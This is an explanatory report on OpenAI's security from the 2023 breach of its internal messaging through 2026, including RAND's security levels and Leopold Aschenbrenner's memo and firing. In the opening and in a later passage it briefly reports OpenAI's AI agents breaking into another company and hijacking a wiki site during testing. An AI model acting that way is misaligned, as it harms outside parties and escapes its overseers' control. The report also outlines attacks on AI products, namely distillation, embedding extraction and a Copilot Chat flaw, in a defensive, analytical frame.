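# OpenAI's internal security from the 2023 breach to the end of 2026

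## What an AI company has to protect and how it can lose it

In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its model designs, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that the company began strengthening its defences in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. In 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into another company during testing, outside researchers gained access to OpenAI's code, and prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

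### Four things worth stealing

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model behaves. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, puts the storage needed for a leading model's weights in the terabytes. It cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost. To use them, he needs computers and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND estimated the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and he may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. He can then run the model without the company's restrictions or monitoring.

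Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished knowledge of how to design and train a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the 2024 study, points out that they vary widely in size. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while a useful trick may take a few sentences to explain. Even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

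Stealing a secret of this kind gives the thief a better way of building models rather than a finished model, and he can use it repeatedly if he has the chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had obtained the technique before its publication could have improved every model it trained afterwards. They also cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory two years behind on methods needs roughly eight times the computing power to keep up. AI companies guard their designs accordingly. When Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, agreed in October 2026 to give staff of the safety nonprofit METR nearly the same access as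 employees, it withheld model architectures as too likely to leak, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Source code overlaps with algorithmic secrets, since much of what a company knows about training exists as code. A thief who takes it gets a working method, including the settings and fixes that a verbal description leaves out. He may also get access to other systems, because programmers sometimes leave passwords in their files. RAND's 2024 study cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes saved to the code-hosting service GitHub contained an unprotected secret. Code is text, so even a large company's collection takes up far less space than a leading model's weights. The code's complexity used to offer some protection, but an intruder can now use an AI agent to search through it.

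An AI company has to protect the answers its model gives to customers, even though it sells them. A single answer is worth almost nothing to a thief, but a large number can be used to train another model to imitate some of the original's abilities, without access to its weights. This practice is called distillation, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of it. Answers can also reveal some of the weights directly. Researchers with ordinary customer access have recovered the embedding matrices of OpenAI models, the tables of numbers that represent pieces of text, though the experts whom RAND consulted disagreed widely about how far such attacks could go.

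The size of what a company is protecting determines which defences can work. If the company physically limited the line out of its data centre to one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about three months to leave, while a page of text (some 3,000 characters) would take about a fortieth of a second. Such a limit could therefore hinder the theft of weights, but not of an idea that fits on a page. RAND includes hardware limits on output among its stronger protections for weights, although its experts disagreed about them. Some thought they were extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought they were ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

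### How the assets get out

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 techniques for stealing model weights, and its 2026 sequel lists 44 for stealing algorithmic insights. Most are variations on a few routes, the most familiar of which is intrusion from outside.

An intrusion often starts with an ordinary weakness. The break-in at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with media software on an employee's home computer. The intruder used a flaw that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Once inside, an intruder looks for passwords and permissions that give access to more systems. How much the intruder gets depends on what the hijacked account can access. The 2023 intruder at OpenAI read staff discussions but did not get into the systems where the company houses and builds its models.

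Insiders already have access to a company's secrets, and may sell them, hand them over out of conviction, or give them up under threat. A government can also train a candidate before he applies for the job. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee whom prosecutors had charged with stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. Many insiders leak secrets unintentionally. At a conference, for example, a skilled questioner can get a technique out of a researcher who thinks they are just talking shop. The 20 specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked such human routes as their highest concern. The panel was small, but its judgement makes sense because people can reveal secrets in conversation, which firewalls don't monitor.

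Departing staff are harder still to deal with. An employer can close their accounts and take back their laptops, but they keep what they remember, and may not realise that a habit they picked up at work counts as a trade secret. RAND's 2024 list had no separate entry for former employees, but the 2026 list does. The change makes sense, since people can remember trade secrets but can't memorise terabytes of weights.

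Attackers can get around a company's own defences through its suppliers. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, an AI assistant for programmers, that could let an attacker extract code and access keys from customers' private files, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. OpenAI has kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and the messaging service Slack, according to NDTV, although the company says it has restricted access to sensitive work. Nearly all AI development also depends on free software components, and an attacker who tampers with one of them may reach every company that installs it.

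An attacker can copy a model through the public product without breaking in. He opens an account, asks a very large number of questions and keeps the answers. The company can cap the number of requests per account, as RAND recommends, and look for suspicious patterns, but an attacker can spread his questions over many accounts, and only withdrawing the product would prevent this kind of copying completely.

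### Least privilege, need-to-know and exfiltration

Exfiltration is the security term for taking data out of an organisation without authorisation. A cook who photographs his restaurant's recipe book and sends the pictures to a competitor has exfiltrated the recipes. The restaurant may not notice, because the book is still on the shelf, and a company can fail to notice a theft of its data for the same reason.

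The American standards agency NIST defines *least privilege* as restricting users' access "to the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". A hotel key card, for example, opens the guest's room and perhaps the gym, and stops working at checkout. NIST's definition also covers programs that act for a user, so an AI agent that fixes a web page should not be able to open payroll records.

Need-to-know applies the same restraint to information, so people receive only what their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an example at an imaginary AI company. A researcher choosing training data asks a colleague how a secret training recipe responds to different data. With no rule in place, the colleague pastes the entire recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop. Anyone who takes over one of those people's accounts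 can then get the recipe. Under a need-to-know rule, the recipe's owners send her a short summary of how data affects the result. She can still do her job, and a thief who breaks into her account gets the summary instead of the full recipe.

Both principles limit how much the company can lose through one dishonest employee or one stolen password, but they do not prevent a person from stealing material he needs access to for his own work.

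### RAND's five security levels

Whether a company's defences are good enough depends on who is attacking. RAND's 2024 study therefore defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should be able to stop. The figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
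| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

An insider counts as a level 3 attacker, even if he works alone and without a budget, because his access makes up for both. RAND warned that insiders remain one of the greatest risks to a company at level 2, which can have sound passwords, encrypted disks and outside security tests without being adequately protected against a dishonest employee. Least privilege is required from level 1, but formal programmes for detecting insiders start at level 3.

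RAND describes level 4 as likely to stop most of the operations it covers, but says only that one could plausibly claim the same of level 5, which it considered impossible to achieve as of 2024. The experts agreed closely on the first two levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought level 3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a determined great power. The levels match defences to attackers, and RAND did not tell companies which one to reach.

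The five definitions have not changed. A June 2024 revision added acknowledgements, corrected formatting and expanded an appendix. The larger change came on 20 July 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed the original scale "weight security levels" and added a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, based on the same five attackers. A company can be at, for example, level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, so one that claims to have reached "level 4" now needs to specify which scale it means.

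*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for Level 5. Companies would have to start on its requirements now to be ready by 2028 or 2029. These include a network with no outside connections and a physical cap on the data that can leave the machines holding the weights. The paper lists Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, as a contributor, with the caveat that contributing does not imply endorsement.

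### Why researchers expect to read one another's work

AI research developed in universities, where doctoral students learn from other people's papers and code and build their careers by publishing. Results that nobody else can examine earn little credit. Scientists who moved to companies kept these habits, and for years their employers let them publish work of great commercial value. Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017. In the same year, researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind published the work on human preferences that led to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

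Companies have since become much more guarded towards outsiders, but OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep research relatively open among their own staff. They do this partly to recruit people with this training, who want to be able to follow their colleagues' work, and partly because they expect it to lead to breakthroughs. Openness is also practical, because many people often have to work on a new training method before it succeeds, and the person who sees why it fails may be on another team.

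Researchers' habit of explaining their work also helps spies. Researchers tend to answer a technical question that sounds like professional interest, and in a field this complicated a spy can easily find a plausible reason to ask one. Protection against the strongest attackers would therefore change how researchers work. At level 5 for algorithmic insights, the most sensitive research could not leave approved secure sites, and nobody could work on it from home. The researcher in RAND's imaginary company could not put her question to a colleague, because she would not know who worked on the recipe. Some specialists told RAND that such measures were necessary, while others stressed the disruption, and neither group generally denied the other's point. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

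## The 2023 break-in to OpenAI's internal messages

The New York Times revealed the break-in on 4 July 2024, in an article that also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The article relied on two anonymous sources who knew about the incident. OpenAI has since confirmed parts of the account, and a Reuters report carried by NDTV added some details in November 2026.

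### What the intruder reached

According to the Times, the intruder got into an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technologies and stole details from their discussions. OpenAI told Reuters that the intruder had accessed only Slack channels available to the whole company. Slack also has private channels, which only invited members can read. The forum the Times described was probably the company-wide Slack channels.

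OpenAI's description is partly reassuring, because a company can keep its most sensitive discussions in restricted channels. But a thief can read a company-wide channel from almost any employee's account, without working out which researcher or team to target. If those channels held details of GPT-4, as Reuters reported, OpenAI was not restricting those details to employees who needed them.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, around the time of the break-in, and kept its architecture and training methods secret. The Times had mentioned only details about the design of the company's technologies, and Reuters named no source for the link to GPT-4. Neither article specifies what the intruder copied. The material could have ranged from a passing remark about the model's size to a full explanation of a training method.

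The intruder did not get into the systems that hold OpenAI's models, so a theft of weights is very unlikely. A photo caption in The Star's copy of the article adds that the breach did not reveal the code behind those systems. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reported a belief that no algorithms had leaked either. That is hard to reconcile with the theft of design details, because people who discuss how a model works usually discuss its algorithms too. It is also unclear whether the barriers around the model systems stopped the intruder or the intruder never tried to get past them.

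### Whom OpenAI told

Executives told employees about the break-in at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The Times published its article fifteen months after the staff meeting.

In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline over a bug that revealed users' payment details, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* recalls. Unlike the break-in, the company explained this fault publicly, though it could hardly have kept quiet about an outage that its users had noticed. Still, the difference fits one of the executives' reasons for not disclosing the break-in, which was that the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners.

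That reason makes sense if the purpose of disclosure is to let people protect themselves. Customers can cancel a card if its number leaks, but they can do nothing about a leaked description of GPT-4. Companies rarely announce the theft of their secrets, and the reporting duties that now apply to large AI developers did not exist in 2023.

Government officials and other AI companies also had an interest in knowing about the break-in. In July 2023, three months after the staff meeting, OpenAI and other leading AI companies made voluntary commitments on safety and security to the White House. There is no public sign that OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the officials who accepted those commitments. Other AI companies might have wanted to check their own messaging systems, and OpenAI could have warned them without revealing anything about GPT-4.

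### A private individual

The executives also believed that the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the incident a threat to national security. OpenAI has not published the evidence for this belief. Attackers often hide their identity by using other people's computers and accounts, and OpenAI reached its conclusion without the FBI, which can use court orders to get records from internet providers and can compare one break-in with others. The finding of no known ties is therefore weaker than it would be if the FBI had looked for them.

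Even a private hacker working alone could harm national security by later selling what he stole to a government. OpenAI could not prevent this by fixing the vulnerability he used, because he would already have a copy. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) quotes Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, as saying that "state-backed cybercrime groups and mercenaries" were aggressively targeting AI companies.

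The executives' belief about the intruder, even if correct, was a poor reason not to call the FBI. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime in the United States whether or not a foreign government benefits, and the FBI also investigates thieves with no government ties. A company can also report a crime confidentially. The executives' reasons may explain why OpenAI made no public announcement, but they are a much weaker explanation for why it did not ask for help.

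Some employees drew the opposite conclusion from the same belief, because they were worried about the next theft while the executives were judging the harm from this one. As GZERO Media summarised their concern, if a private individual could break into OpenAI's systems, so could a foreign adversary such as China. The argument is serious because a lone hacker belongs to the bottom two of RAND's security levels and leading state agencies to the top two, so a successful break-in by a lone hacker reflected worse on OpenAI's defences than one by a state agency would have.

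They had reason to worry about China in particular. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress about Chinese hackers who had used the company's systems to attack federal government networks. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had failed to keep them out even though it was much larger than OpenAI and had far more experience of security.

The employees' argument applies directly to algorithmic secrets, because employees were discussing some of them on the company-wide forum that the intruder entered. It is weaker for the model weights. OpenAI kept those on systems that the intruder did not enter, so the break-in reveals little about how hard they would be to steal.

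The executives could also have pointed out that the theft was unlikely to put anyone in danger. The Times noted that studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found the AI of the day not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, answered "No, probably not" when asked whether the company's latest technology could be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. Meta was giving its own designs away. This is a good argument about GPT-4 as a product but a weaker one about what the theft showed, since OpenAI was going on to build more capable models that its staff would discuss on the same kind of system.

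### What a thief can learn from a conversation

A company can keep its model weights on a few well-guarded servers, but it cannot confine its researchers' knowledge that way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A messaging system is especially useful to a thief because researchers use it to explain their ideas to one another, often with the reasons behind them.

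Stolen internal messages can be useful even without the model weights. Suppose a team spends two months on a change to its training method, finds that it makes the model worse, and posts a message explaining why. Researchers rarely publish such results, but a rival who reads the message can skip the experiment, saving two months and the computing time. Other messages might show which of several approaches the company has chosen, or which employee understands a technique best. A foreign intelligence service could use that employee's name to decide whom to approach, and a hacker could use the details of a project to write a convincing fake email to the people working on it. It is not publicly known whether the 2023 intruder found anything this useful.

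Such knowledge loses value as the field moves on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025 that the cost of producing a model of a given level falls roughly fourfold a year as methods improve. At that rate, the cost would have fallen more than fivefold in the fifteen months between the staff meeting and the Times article. Much of what the intruder copied was therefore probably out of date by the time the public learned of the theft. It would have been most valuable to a rival in the first few months, when nobody outside OpenAI could know to look for signs of its use.

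*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of open research questions, judges that protecting algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than protecting model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although it noted other security breaches at leading AI companies. Public records of breaches depend on what companies disclose or journalists discover, and the 2023 breach at OpenAI did not become public until July 2024.

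### The revelation and OpenAI's response

OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the Times article, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). It then sent a short statement to Jackson, who was writing for the technology site TechRepublic. OpenAI said it had told its board and employees about the incident the year before and had "identified and fixed the underlying issue". This confirmed that the incident had happened and that OpenAI had discussed it internally. The fuller account of what the intruder took and why executives kept quiet still depended on the two anonymous sources.

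Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had sent the board a memo criticising the company's security. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, told the Times that OpenAI disagreed with his descriptions of its security, including this incident. Matt Knight, then head of security, told the paper that OpenAI had begun investing in security years before it launched ChatGPT. That may well be true, but it does not bear on whether the company should have reported the theft.

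Two days before the article came out, the engineer Pedro José Pereira Vieito pointed out that the ChatGPT app for Mac computers stored users' conversations in plain text, so a hacker who got into the computer could read them without breaking any encryption. OpenAI soon updated the app to encrypt the conversations. Morris (2024) reported the two stories together in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, though the app's flaw and the break-in were technically unrelated.

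On 22 July five US senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the company's safety and employment practices. In the letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), they cited the Times article and asked how OpenAI would stop criminals or foreign adversaries from stealing a model, research or intellectual property. They also asked whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity. They did not ask, in any of their twelve numbered questions, why OpenAI had kept the break-in from the public and the FBI. NDTV reported that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI applied "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process". The company also said staff had ways to raise concerns.

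Press reports have continued to push OpenAI into acknowledging incidents. According to Nolan (2026), the company did not confirm that its AI agents had hijacked a German wiki site until September 2026, after Reuters had reported it.

### One incident or two

The accounts disagree about whether the break-in happened before Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI. Bourgeois said that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner arrived. That fits the April 2023 date of the staff meeting, since he joined as part of the first superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

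Aschenbrenner gave a different order of events in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he wrote his memo and shared it with colleagues a few weeks before a "major security incident" prompted him to send it to board members. That incident would have happened after he joined OpenAI, so it cannot be the one that executives described to staff in April. The Times, however, took his remark to refer to the same break-in. Reuters later reported only that he shared the memo with board members after the hack, later in 2023, which does not settle the matter.

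Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had a second serious incident in 2023 that it has never described publicly. One side could also have the dates wrong. According to a footnote in the interview transcript, a link that has since been withdrawn did not point to the incident Aschenbrenner meant, but the footnote does not identify the right one. A second incident is a reasonable inference from his words, but nobody has confirmed it.

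The method of entry is also unknown. OpenAI said it fixed an "underlying issue", which suggests a specific weakness. This could have been a flaw in its own software, a badly configured account or a fault at a supplier. A similar break-in at Anthropic shows that a supplier is a realistic possibility. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral Systems said it had got into Slack channels where Anthropic's employees discussed sensitive details of models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #192*, attributed that access to weaknesses in third-party systems. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that bugs found by outside researchers in 2026 exposed OpenAI's own messages again.

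OpenAI has not publicly named the 2023 intruder or explained how it discovered the break-in. It is not known how long the intruder had been reading the channels before the discovery, or whether anyone else has a copy of what they took.

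## Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo and his dismissal

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner was a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for a successor to reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method may fail once a model's answers are too complicated for people to judge. That year he also wrote an internal memo about security, although security was not his job. According to NDTV, three people familiar with the memo told Reuters that its title was "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

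The memo's title was probably a bitter joke, meaning that if Chinese spies could freely study OpenAI's work, the company was doing China's research for it. OpenAI has not published the memo. Aschenbrenner later said he had thought the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets.

### From the memo to the firing

Most of what is known about how OpenAI received the memo comes from Aschenbrenner's interview with Patel, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He said most of the colleagues and leaders who first saw it called it helpful. The trouble began when he sent it to a couple of board members after the security incident.

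Within days, he said, OpenAI's leaders made clear they were very unhappy, apparently because the board had pressed them about security. Human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He said someone there also told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

In November 2023 the board fired Altman, and almost all the staff signed a letter calling for the directors to resign. Aschenbrenner was one of the few who did not. He thought the directors had lost too much trust to stay, but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace them. He still had support inside the company, and a few months before his dismissal he was promoted, with praise from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

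In the spring of 2024 a lawyer took Aschenbrenner aside for a conversation that, he said, soon turned adversarial. The lawyer asked whether the government should be involved in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do anything a human brain can, and how secure it should be. The lawyer also asked about his team's loyalty to the company and what he had been doing while the board was trying to remove Altman. OpenAI went through his digital records, spoke to some of his colleagues and fired him in April.

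The Information first reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The article relied on one person with knowledge of the situation, and its reporters could not establish what either man had leaked.

Izmailov did not write the memo but was dismissed on the same charge, which complicates the idea that OpenAI was simply punishing Aschenbrenner for writing it. The two dismissals may point to a wider search for leaks. But Izmailov had also worked on safety, and Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner's account covers only his own case, so it does not help to choose between these explanations.

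### The document OpenAI treated as a leak

According to Aschenbrenner, the leak was a document he spent a day writing in 2023, a couple of months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team. It listed safety and security measures he thought the company would need on the way to AGI. He removed a reference to a future computing cluster, then used his work account to share the document with three outside researchers for comment. It still contained a link to internal slides, which the researchers could not open. He said OpenAI's staff often shared safety ideas with outside researchers for comment.

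When Aschenbrenner pressed OpenAI to identify the confidential part, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He replied that the dates were not secret, because OpenAI had announced a four-year goal for the superalignment team in July 2023. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* repeated this defence.

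This defence works well for the dates but does not cover the rest of the line. If Aschenbrenner meant that OpenAI expected AGI within a few years and had set no deadlines for preparing for it, the three researchers learned something about the company's internal planning that it had not announced. That could embarrass OpenAI, but a rival could not have used it to build a better model.

According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI added some smaller complaints. It said he had been unforthcoming because he could not at first remember who had received the document, which was more than six months old by then. It also objected to his discussing policy with outsiders, including someone at a think tank with whom he had shared his view that AGI would become a government project.

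### OpenAI's account

OpenAI told Business Insider that the issues Aschenbrenner raised internally and with the board were not the reasons for his dismissal, according to NDTV. Bourgeois, the spokesperson, told The New York Times, in an article carried by The Star, that the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

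In these statements, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the warning from human resources. Its silence is weak evidence for either side, because employers rarely discuss a former employee's disciplinary record, partly because the person might sue, and OpenAI may have evidence about the leak that it chose not to publish.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he raised security concerns inside the company and with the board, and that OpenAI later dismissed him. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) confirms that the official reason was leaking. Reuters' sources support his claims that he wrote the memo and that board members received it. Aschenbrenner is the only source for the warning, the remark about racism, the lawyer's questions and the contents of the planning document.

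Aschenbrenner's most important claim is that OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if not for the memo. When Patel asked about this, Aschenbrenner said more precisely that the company had fired him, rather than warning him, because he already had a warning over the memo.

This makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. OpenAI may have acted because of the planning document, as it says, and chosen dismissal because of the earlier warning, as Aschenbrenner says. Many employers punish a second offence more severely, but his first was telling the board about a security problem. If he reported the conversation accurately, his security concerns contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI's denial is true only of the immediate cause.

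Personal friction may have played a part too. One OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was willing to annoy his superiors to an alarming degree. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, admired the same forcefulness because Aschenbrenner had taken up his stalled proposal for marking text written by ChatGPT. Aschenbrenner conceded that he had not always been diplomatic about security. He said OpenAI could reasonably have parted with him openly over their disagreements.

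Goldman also reports an allegation that Aschenbrenner casually told the head of another AI company how many specialised chips OpenAI had. Two people said they had overheard the remark at a holiday party. Representatives of both men denied this, and the alleged remark was not related to the dismissal.

### Whether the incident was the 2023 break-in

By Aschenbrenner's account, the incident that prompted him to go to the board happened after he joined OpenAI, so it was not the early 2023 break-in. The timing of his dismissal helps to check this. He said that OpenAI fired him just before his "cliff", the date when a new employee's first shares become their own. At most technology companies, this comes after one year. If his contract followed this pattern, he joined no earlier than April 2023, the month executives told staff about the break-in.

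That fits OpenAI's statement, quoted in Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*, that it had dealt with the break-in before Aschenbrenner arrived. Board members had the memo by the end of 2023, so the incident he meant would fall between April and December of that year.

### Why he put secrets before weights

In June 2024, two months after his dismissal, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting that AGI could arrive by about 2027. Its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, is probably the closest public substitute for his memo.

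His argument is mainly about timing. He thought a stolen copy of GPT-4 would do China little good without the methods used to build it. Weights would become far more valuable once a model could do AI research itself, because a thief could then run many copies to build its successor. But companies were already working out how to build such a model in 2024. They were trying reinforcement learning and artificially generated training data, among other things, to keep improving their models as useful human-written text ran short. If a company waited until the model was finished to tighten security, its rivals might already have the methods.

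Aschenbrenner expected that companies would need new hardware and differently designed data centres to protect their model weights against a state. He expected these to take years to build, so companies could not wait a few years before starting.

Aschenbrenner measured the value of algorithmic secrets in computing power. He estimated that better methods made computing about half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) more efficient each year, or tenfold over two years. He guessed that American restrictions on chip exports roughly tripled the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories. On these figures, a year's worth of leaked methods would cancel out the restrictions.

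The annual rate is reasonable and close to the one RAND cites. The comparison is more doubtful, because it assumes that China would get all of the year's methods through leaks and would have discovered none of them itself.

Aschenbrenner used an example from the history of the atomic bomb to show how much a small secret can matter. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, found that it might work in a reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish. A German physicist, Walther Bothe, made the same measurement incorrectly and had no published result to check it against. The German project turned to heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner considers a decisive mistake.

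Aschenbrenner thought AI companies were protecting their secrets badly. He wrote that thousands of people across the leading companies could access the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He believed that only dozens of people at each company needed the details of any particular breakthrough, and that the company could vet and monitor them closely while their colleagues knew only the general idea.

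He pointed to trading firms as evidence that this could work. Their employees could give away a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the firms keep their secrets. Those firms mostly guard against competitors, however, and Aschenbrenner also worried about intelligence agencies. He wanted much stronger measures against a determined state, including data centres cut off from outside networks, research in secure rooms and limits on employees' freedom to leave. He thought companies could not manage this without the government, which can vet people more thoroughly and threaten them with prison for leaking.

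### Objections to the essay

Aschenbrenner accepted that one company might lose to its competitors if strict security slowed its research by 10 per cent. But he argued that the United States would gain if every company accepted the same delay, because 90 per cent of the progress would remain American instead of leaking at once. He also thought companies would find it less painful to tighten security gradually than to have the government impose everything in a crisis.

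The 10 per cent was an illustration, and he had no measurement of how burdensome his strongest proposals would be. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, warns that security strong enough to stop states would greatly slow safety research, as well as work on more capable models. This matters for Aschenbrenner's case because he wanted the United States to keep its lead partly to give safety researchers more time.

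Rivals may also rediscover a secret without stealing it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said the company had told senior American officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek then became the first laboratory outside the United States to replicate OpenAI's breakthrough in reasoning, the kind of advance Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect. How much DeepSeek relied on the outputs of OpenAI's models is disputed. If a competitor can catch up that quickly by legitimate means, keeping a method secret gains a company only a few months.

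Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026. Nobody outside the companies and the intelligence agencies can fully check this, but the gap between American and Chinese models offers some indirect evidence. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, even though the United States had roughly 16 times as much AI computing power.

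Aschenbrenner had expected American companies to be years ahead of Chinese ones if they could keep their secrets. The gap has been smaller than that, either because many of the secrets leaked, as he feared, or because he underestimated how much Chinese companies could do without them. 80,000 Hours says these companies are inventive but also depend on American help. The size of the gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

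In *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant?*, the political writer Richard Hanania accepted that some of the security proposals looked like easy improvements, but he objected to the idea of a race and questioned the assumption that China would make an all-out effort to build AGI. He argued that if China was not yet doing so, Americans who called AI a decisive weapon might persuade it to start. Aschenbrenner thought that China's leaders had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI, and took this as a reason to improve security before they did. Companies could avoid much of the risk Hanania described by improving their security quietly.

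It is also unclear how large a lead the United States needs. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reported in December 2026 that nobody consulted on a visit to Washington had a clear answer, and argued that fear of China was stronger than the evidence justified. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave reasonable time for safety work, and that one or two months would leave none. The current lead of about half a year falls between the two, well short of what he wanted.

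OpenAI also could not respond to fears about China by refusing to hire Chinese citizens. The Star notes that federal and California law forbid it to exclude people because of their nationality, and Knight, then its head of security, said the company needed "the best and brightest minds". This gives some context for the remark about racism. A warning about the Chinese government can turn into suspicion of Chinese colleagues, and a human resources department would have reason to guard against that. But nothing public suggests that Aschenbrenner's memo encouraged such suspicion, and a company can limit each employee's access regardless of where they were born.

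Aschenbrenner also had a financial stake in his forecasts. When he published the essay, he launched an investment firm, also called Situational Awareness. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, and a spokesperson told Goldman that he had almost all his wealth in it. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund lost 65 per cent after fees in the third quarter of 2026. This stake is a reason for caution about his AGI predictions. It has less bearing on the 2023 memo, which he wrote as an employee before the fund existed, although some former colleagues suspected that he was already preparing the fund while at OpenAI.

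### How one rule can stop a spy and silence a critic

A confidentiality rule usually applies whatever the employee's reason for sharing information. If OpenAI forbids staff to send internal plans to outsiders, the rule covers both an engineer who sells them to a rival and a researcher who wants a second opinion on safety. The company can enforce the rule by searching accounts for documents sent to outsiders. Such a search might catch the engineer, but in Aschenbrenner's case it found a months-old document about preparedness.

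Critics are at greater risk when many people break the rule. Aschenbrenner said that sharing documents like his was normal. If so, OpenAI could have found similar breaches by other employees and was free to choose whose accounts to search. An employee who has shared similar documents may then keep quiet about a security problem to avoid attracting attention.

OpenAI had good reason to keep Aschenbrenner's memo from outsiders, since a list of a company's security weaknesses would help anyone trying to break in. That reason does not apply to the board, which is responsible for overseeing the company and cannot correct problems it does not know about. OpenAI did not call his message to the board a leak, but by his account it disciplined him for sending it.

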